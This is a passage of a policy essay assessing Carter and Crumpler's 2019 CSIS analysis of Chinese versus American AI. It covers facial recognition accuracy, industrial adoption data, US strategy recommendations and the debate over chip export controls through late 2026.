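Baidu's cars avoid the problem that held back its search engine, because a test car can collect data about London's streets even if no one there has chosen Baidu, and Uber and Lyft already have the customers.

### Facial recognition

For facial recognition, Carter and Crumpler relied on interviews. People at leading companies around the world, including Chinese ones, agreed that American companies were generally ahead technically, even though SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision had some of the largest deployments. But many of the Chinese companies each said that they were ahead of the Americans and that the rest of the Chinese industry was behind, claims that can't all have been true.

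Crumpler used a better method in *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems*, a 2020 CSIS post under his byline alone. It draws on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. NIST runs different companies' algorithms on the same photographs, so the results don't rely on companies' claims about their own products.

Face recognition has two main tasks. In identification, an algorithm searches a large collection of faces for the person in a new photo. The best algorithm in 2020 failed to rank the right person first in 0.08 percent of searches of 1.6 million mugshots, compared with 4.1 percent for the best in 2014. In verification, an algorithm checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. The best one missed 0.03 percent of true matches on visa photos, compared with 0.64 percent for the median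 algorithm.

Both of the leading algorithms in 2020 came from Yitu, a Chinese company. The CSIS post names Yitu only in its notes, and doesn't mention that it is Chinese or connect the result to what Carter and Crumpler wrote in September 2019. Yitu's result is hard to reconcile with a general American lead in accuracy only months earlier. But two first places for one company aren't enough to rank whole countries, and NIST can only test algorithms that developers submit.

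Facial recognition algorithms that work well on clear photographs also may not work well in the street. One leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 percent on mugshots to 9.3 percent on photos of people who weren't posing. In a 2017 test on video from a sports venue, the best algorithm identified 87 percent of people from one camera, and the median algorithm identified 40 percent.

Accuracy also depends on a system's settings. Users can require a high confidence score before the system reports a match, which prevents false matches but hides many true ones. For one group of algorithms, requiring 99 percent confidence raised the share of missed matches from 4.7 to 35 percent. Crumpler concludes that regulators should plan for more accurate systems. He expects more of the harm to come from systems that work as accuracy improves, because they let governments and companies track people in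 public.

### Why traditional industries were the real test

Carter and Crumpler thought most of China's successes so far were consumer products or improvements inside companies that were already good at technology, both of fairly low value. They expected most of the value of AI to come from uses such as predicting when factory machines will break, detecting bank fraud, pricing insurance and managing traffic. An analyst they quote said that general chatbots were much easier to build than algorithms for banking, construction or mining, which require knowledge of the industry and its cooperation.

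They also require data, which a factory that keeps its maintenance records on paper can't supply. The authors therefore paid a lot of attention to digitization, the degree to which firms use software to run and record their operations.

| Measure | China | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitization of industry | – | – | 3.7 times |
| Software spending, 2018 forecast | $23 billion | $295 billion | 13 times |
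| Software as a share of IT spending | 5% | 30% | 6 times |
| Computing workloads on the public cloud, 2020 forecast | 29% | 45% | 1.6 times |

The gap in software spending looks larger than it was. The American economy was about one and a half times the size of China's in 2018, and adjusting for that reduces the American lead from 13 times to about nine. Chinese companies also had a history of using pirated software, as Carter and Crumpler note, and pirated software doesn't appear in spending figures.

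The gap in cloud computing was much smaller, but it mattered more for the future. A company that rents computing and AI services over the internet needs fewer specialists of its own, and a small monthly fee is easier to justify than a large purchase. But fewer than half of Chinese companies in manufacturing, travel, logistics and industrial services used the cloud. Many had a mix of old systems that were hard to move, or worried about security. Chinese cloud providers had also built their services mainly for online shopping and games.

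In one survey of managers, nearly 90 percent of Chinese manufacturers were still in the early stages of digitization. In another, more than 40 percent of companies in traditional industries did not yet treat AI as a strategic priority.

### The case that China led in data and adoption

Richard Uber, then a US Air Force major, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University. Using information up to the end of 2020, he lists data and adoption among China's strengths. The views are his own rather than official policy.

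Crumpler relies partly on an August 2019 ranking by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, released a month before he and Carter published. The United States ranked first overall with 44.2 points out of 100, China second with 32.3 and the European Union third with 23.5. But China came first in data and adoption, with the United States second in data and third in adoption.

The disagreement over adoption is mostly about what to count. The ranking counted employees at firms that were using AI or trying it out, so a company with 50,000 workers and one small pilot project would add all 50,000 to the total. Carter and Crumpler looked instead at whether firms had the software and records to use AI well. Chinese firms could easily have been ahead in trying AI but behind in benefiting from it. Uber himself warns that some firms may have claimed to use AI just to look supportive of national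 goals.

Uber points to the size of China's market and its capacity to collect information, and his summary of China's weaknesses doesn't mention data problems. His best evidence comes from the pandemic. In early 2020, Alipay, Alibaba's payment app, put a contact-tracing tool on millions of phones in one province within two or three weeks, and the system went nationwide a week later. Companies and officials could combine data very quickly when the state wanted them to. That weakens Carter and Crumpler's argument about access to data, at least in an emergency, but combining data quickly doesn't improve a factory's records of its machines.

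### AI+ in Chinese industry by late 2026

The AI+ plan of August 2025 is meant to fix the weakness that Carter and Crumpler described. Scott Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that it would fall short. A similar policy signal, the "Internet+" campaign to spread internet services through the economy, had succeeded in the 2010s, but mobile payments and food delivery already worked, so companies mainly needed money to grow. A hospital, by contrast, needs months or years of work to fit AI to its procedures, existing systems and the law, and investors had become less willing to pay for that. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025 from a year earlier.

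Official figures for 2026 sound much better. China's planning agency puts the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 percent, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. This figure isn't directly comparable to the plan's 2027 target of 70 percent, which is for AI devices, agents and applications, not for industries.

A count of firms is easier to interpret. In August, Xinhua's Korean-language article *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reported that just over 30 percent of manufacturers use AI. That figure covers only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million), and smaller firms probably use AI less. It and the 80 percent figure could both be true if an industry counts as "penetrated" once some of its firms use AI. Officials whose careers depend on meeting targets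 have a reason to prefer the 80 percent, and Carter and Crumpler worry about data quality because of this kind of incentive.

The government has also set up more than 30 national bases where companies can try out AI before committing to it. One, in the eastern city of Jinan, works on industrial software. Xinhua says it is meant to address software that is hard to upgrade and use, and developers who don't understand industrial settings well enough. These problems are similar to those of 2019. China has made progress since then, but even the state's figures suggest that most manufacturers have yet to adopt AI.

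### Chinese models abroad

Foreign use of Chinese AI has grown in a way that Carter and Crumpler did not expect. Chan says Chinese open-weight models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on them, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House official David Edelman says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite feeling uncomfortable about it, because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

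Download counts are a rough measure of use. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide but notes that this includes repeat downloads. Airbnb's choice of a Chinese model is stronger evidence, since a company with customers in many countries is unlikely to rely on a model that understands only Chinese users.

Language models weakened the argument about user data because they learn mostly from text that anyone can collect from the web. Baidu needed Japanese users, or a Japanese app, to learn how people in Japan write and search, but Alibaba could train Qwen on Japanese and English web pages without customers in either language. Some Chinese developers have also trained on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, although Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress.

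The same change made China's consumer data less of an advantage, because billions of purchase and payment records do little to help a model learn to write or program. Downloads also bring in little foreign data. When a company such as Airbnb runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer doesn't see what users type. American companies that run their models as online services can learn from how people use them, where their privacy terms allow it, and also earn far more from the models.

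The argument about industrial data has held up better. Very little of what happens inside a steel mill or a mine is on the public web, so a company that wants AI to run its machines still has to record how they behave.

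## How the United States should respond

Crumpler and colleagues launched *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* in March 2018, a year and a half before the China study. They used "machine intelligence" to mean systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence. Co-author Josh Elliot explained in Defense One's *Needed* (2018) that the term "AI" makes people think of killer robots, and that he and his colleagues wanted less hyperbole.

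Elliot and two other co-authors worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a technology contractor that also paid for the report. The company could expect more business if the government adopted AI seriously. But Elliot gave a reasonable argument for a new strategy. He said the Obama administration's 2016 plan had "kind of gone stale" while other countries were announcing theirs.

### The 2018 strategy

Most of the recommendations appear in AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* (2018). Crumpler and his colleagues wanted the federal government to:

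- pay for long-term, risky research that companies have little reason to fund;
- train more people in computer science, programming and the development of AI models;
- release more government data, while protecting privacy and improving the data's quality;
- lead the development of standards for safety, ethics and control, and work with companies on ways to test and certify AI systems.

Elliot suggested that DARPA and the Pentagon's office for working with startups fund a research consortium of government and industry, and that the National Science Foundation fund the universities.

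The authors wrote that "the apocalyptic warnings voiced by some in the tech community are overblown", but they took other AI risks seriously, including biased algorithms, loss of privacy, and systems that are unsafe or hard to control. They also thought people would stop trusting AI if nobody governed it. One of their examples was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had been officially rebuked in 2017 for mishandling British patients' records.

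"Overblown" was a confident judgment about a technology that was changing so fast, and some of the graver warnings now have official backing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) links the latest American chip rules to worries about AI's use in hacking and in designing biological weapons. Testing and certification make sense whether or not the dangers are overblown, but Washington was slow to act on that advice. Chan (2026) told Congress in April that policy on AI risks was still largely undeveloped and that the government had left them mostly to companies.

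### The argument that AI is not zero-sum

Carter and Crumpler kept much of this program in 2019 and added an argument about China. It has four steps:

1. AI development is not zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is not always the other's loss. Chinese advances can help American developers, through both collaboration and competition.
2. The United States benefits heavily from Chinese students, researchers and capital.
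3. Cutting these off would therefore damage American innovation.
4. So Washington should concentrate on building its own capacity, and restrict only unique technologies with direct military applications.

The best evidence for the second step comes from universities. Carter and Crumpler report that nearly 80 percent of graduate students in American computer science programs were international and that "more than a third" were from China. It isn't clear whether they mean a third of all the students or only of the international ones. If they mean the international ones, students from China would be about 27 percent of the total. The accompanying graph also stops at 2015. Still, American universities could not have quickly replaced even a quarter of these students.

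The evidence on investment is weaker. In 2017 Chinese companies backed 31 deals with American startups, and American companies backed 20 in China. Chinese investors put more than $3 billion into American technology startups in 2018. These numbers don't show whether the startups could have raised the money elsewhere, and in Silicon Valley many probably could have. Carter and Crumpler also point to research centers that Chinese and American companies had opened in each other's countries, such as Baidu's 200-person laboratory in Silicon Valley and the centers Google, Amazon and IBM had in China.

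They complained that Congress had passed little to advance American AI but two major laws to hold back China's. One restricted Chinese investment in important new technologies, and the other, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, limited their export.

### What Carter and Crumpler recommended

First, they wanted the federal government to spend more on AI. By their estimate, it was investing $3–5 billion at best in developing AI, or about 0.1 percent of a $4 trillion budget. They called this "paltry" but didn't say how much would be enough. They were more specific about how to use the money, which they wanted to pay for not only research but also infrastructure, incentives for traditional industries to use AI, and work on security and risk management.

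Carter and Crumpler also thought the US government's policies were undermining each other. The Trump administration's executive order of February 2019 called for a skilled AI workforce, while the same administration restricted visas and cut education budgets. Officials worried that Chinese companies had free access to consumer data, yet sought tighter limits on how American companies use it. Carter and Crumpler didn't want to copy China's data rules, but they asked policymakers to consider how policies on immigration, education, exports and data could harm AI development. They also warned that American AI companies would find it harder to grow if they lost access to foreign markets.

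Their last recommendation was to govern AI in a way that manages its risks "without throttling innovation". They wrote that "perhaps the greatest risk to the U.S. AI ecosystem is public fear", and contrasted American distrust with Chinese enthusiasm. They supported this broad claim with only two examples of caution, strict limits on testing driverless cars and San Francisco's ban on the use of facial recognition by city agencies and police.

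Both examples have become less convincing. Waymo's driverless taxis have spread despite the caution. And if Crumpler was right in 2020 about the harm that accurate facial recognition can do, San Francisco had a good reason for its ban that did not depend on misunderstanding the technology.

### Leadership and military power

Carter and Crumpler want the United States to stay ahead in AI, which seems to conflict with their claim that AI is not zero-sum, since only one country can be first. They can fairly reply that the benefits of AI don't depend on which country leads. An American hospital gains from a better way to find tumors even if the method was developed in China.

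But they don't apply this reasoning to people and money. They say one of America's greatest advantages is that China is "pouring its elite talent and investment capital" into American companies and institutions, and warn against sending these resources back to help China "at U.S. expense". Competition for researchers is close to zero-sum, even if everyone can read their papers, because a researcher can't work full-time in both countries. Keeping Chinese researchers in America helps the United States partly because China loses them.

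Military power is a bigger problem for the argument, because an army's strength matters only relative to its opponents'. The 2018 strategy reflects this view. An extract published in ThePrint as *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations* describes a technological competition that would "define the balance of global power for decades". Crumpler and his colleagues expected AI to invent new tactics and coordinate large forces, perhaps faster than human commanders could follow.

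The exception for unique technologies with direct military applications is supposed to deal with this. It works for a missile guidance system, but much of AI is not so clearly military. Carter and Crumpler note that computer vision can serve both intelligence analysis and tumor detection. The same goes for the chips that train these systems. An export rule limited to direct military uses would let most of them through, but extending it to every possible military use would restrict most of the industry.

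The United States and China still share some interests. The 2018 paper raised the concern that cheap AI would give small groups new ways to attack. Chan has a similar concern about today's models, because an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese ones so that no single company sees enough to stop it. He recommended common safety protocols and channels for sharing information, though he expected low trust to make them difficult. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create such a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

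### The technology-transfer objection

The same month that Carter and Crumpler published, Hannas and Chang (2019) at CSET described many of the same exchanges as ways for China to acquire American technology. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, they list Chinese enrollment at American universities, investment in American companies, joint research and US-based laboratories among the legal channels. They judge that most AI-related transfers are not illegal, but that many, possibly most, are unmonitored and unknown outside China.

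They call some channels "extralegal" because no outsider checks the transactions, so nobody can tell whether they are legal. Under a "two-bases" arrangement, for example, a scientist recruited by a Chinese talent program stays abroad and sends information home.

Carter and Crumpler anticipated part of this. They wrote that the United States should not "sit back and ignore" the theft of intellectual property, and that the problem was China's "illegal and predatory practices", not its growing ability to innovate. That answers a complaint about theft but not Hannas and Chang, who mostly describe lawful activity. Some of the investment that Carter and Crumpler welcome is also plainly strategic, since by their own figures Chinese state funds supplied $1.3 billion of the roughly $3 billion that went into American startups in 2018.

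However, Hannas and Chang concede that they can't tell from the data whether the exchanges' benefits to the United States outweigh the risks. They very roughly estimate that 2,600 to 3,500 Chinese nationals were doing AI-related graduate or postdoctoral work in the United States.

Their recommendations are also much milder than their diagnosis. They want a government task force to track technology deals and standards for judging which deals serve American interests, but they do not propose lists of banned technologies. They would give foreign AI students a clear path to citizenship, and they call for a larger American science base "to avoid a zero-sum struggle". In practice, they differ from Carter and Crumpler mainly in how closely they want the government to watch technology deals.

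The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later took a harder line. It argued that the United States can't rely only on "running faster", because China subsidizes its industries so heavily and obtains so much foreign technology by theft or pressure. The committee wanted Washington to invest in innovation and deny China critical technologies, especially where China depends on American supplies.

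### The 2021 commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body created by Congress, tried to combine the two approaches in 2021. Like Carter and Crumpler, NSCAI's *Chapter 9* criticizes American leaders for praising AI in speeches but spending little on it, and for tightening visas for skilled workers while talking about a competition for talent. The commission described research and business ties with China as "often mutually beneficial". It proposed "targeted disentanglement", or cutting ties only in selected sectors, along with a regular dialogue with Beijing on technology. The principles in NSCAI's *Chapter 14* (2021) include a promise that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

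A US panel went much further on chips than Carter and Crumpler. It wanted to keep China's semiconductor industry two generations behind America's, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Under its proposal, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would normally refuse to license exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. This would deliberately slow a whole civilian industry, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow exception for military technology.

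### Chip export controls since 2022

Washington took the stricter approach on chips. The first Trump administration had already stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and a year later it added more controls.

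Allen (2023) calls the October 2022 rules a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Washington had previously restricted exports to China according to who would use a product and for what. The new rules dropped that approach, although their purpose was military. American officials had in effect decided that they couldn't separate military AI from civilian AI, as Carter and Crumpler's advice requires.

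The rules left a gap, because a Chinese company that can't import a chip may still rent one in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close it. Data centers and chip sellers must now investigate whether their customers have owners in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Johnson reports that exporters also need new licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), the department's export bureau says it wants to stop companies from evading the controls through "remote computing arrangements".

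The department imposed the rule without the usual public comment period, using the 2018 export law that Carter and Crumpler had criticized. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

### Did the controls slow China or help it?

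Chan says that in the near term, US export controls slowed Chinese AI by making it harder for laboratories to get large amounts of computing power. Chinese developers have compensated by designing models that use only part of their network at a time, and by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on weaker hardware. He thinks smuggled chips, rented foreign computing and training on American models' answers have probably helped too.

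It is hard to say how much of the chip shortage comes from export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would have had fewer chips than American ones under any export policy, although a company that can't buy the best chips also has less reason to budget for them.

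The effect is easier to see in chip factories. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Chinese manufacturers have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and makes each one more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

He first cites market share as evidence that the controls also helped China. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Chinese chips would have gained share even if they hadn't improved, because Washington had taken the best American chips off the market. Production plans are better evidence of progress. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000.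 Chan doesn't expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future, but he thinks China will have enough usable chips for its AI to keep advancing.

Analysts disagree, even within CSIS, about whether China would have built this industry anyway. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch et al. (2024) argue that the controls give China a reason to develop its own chipmaking tools and buy from other countries, which weakens American technological leadership. Their argument resembles Carter and Crumpler's warning about losing foreign markets.

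CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues the opposite, using solar power as a comparison. The United States never restricted exports of equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate production of both the cells and the equipment. The Chinese company Naura is a domestic leader in both solar-cell and chipmaking equipment. The paper attributes China's lag in chipmaking tools to their much greater complexity, and argues that China would have tried to replace American suppliers even without controls.

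The solar example is good evidence about China's intentions, and Chan himself dates China's plan to lead the chip industry to 2014. But the controls may still have affected the pace. Chinese chip buyers had little reason to accept inferior local products while they could still order from Nvidia, and now their orders help Huawei and Cambricon improve. Washington probably sped up an effort that was already under way. The benefit was several years in which Chinese laboratories had less computing power than they wanted.

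Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into American capacity, as Carter and Crumpler advised, though his list of what is missing is rather different. He wants public computing power for university researchers, incentives for American companies to release open-weight models and, above all, more electricity. American data centers are on course to use about 9 percent of the nation's power by 2030, which would be more than twice the amount of electricity they used in 2024. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.
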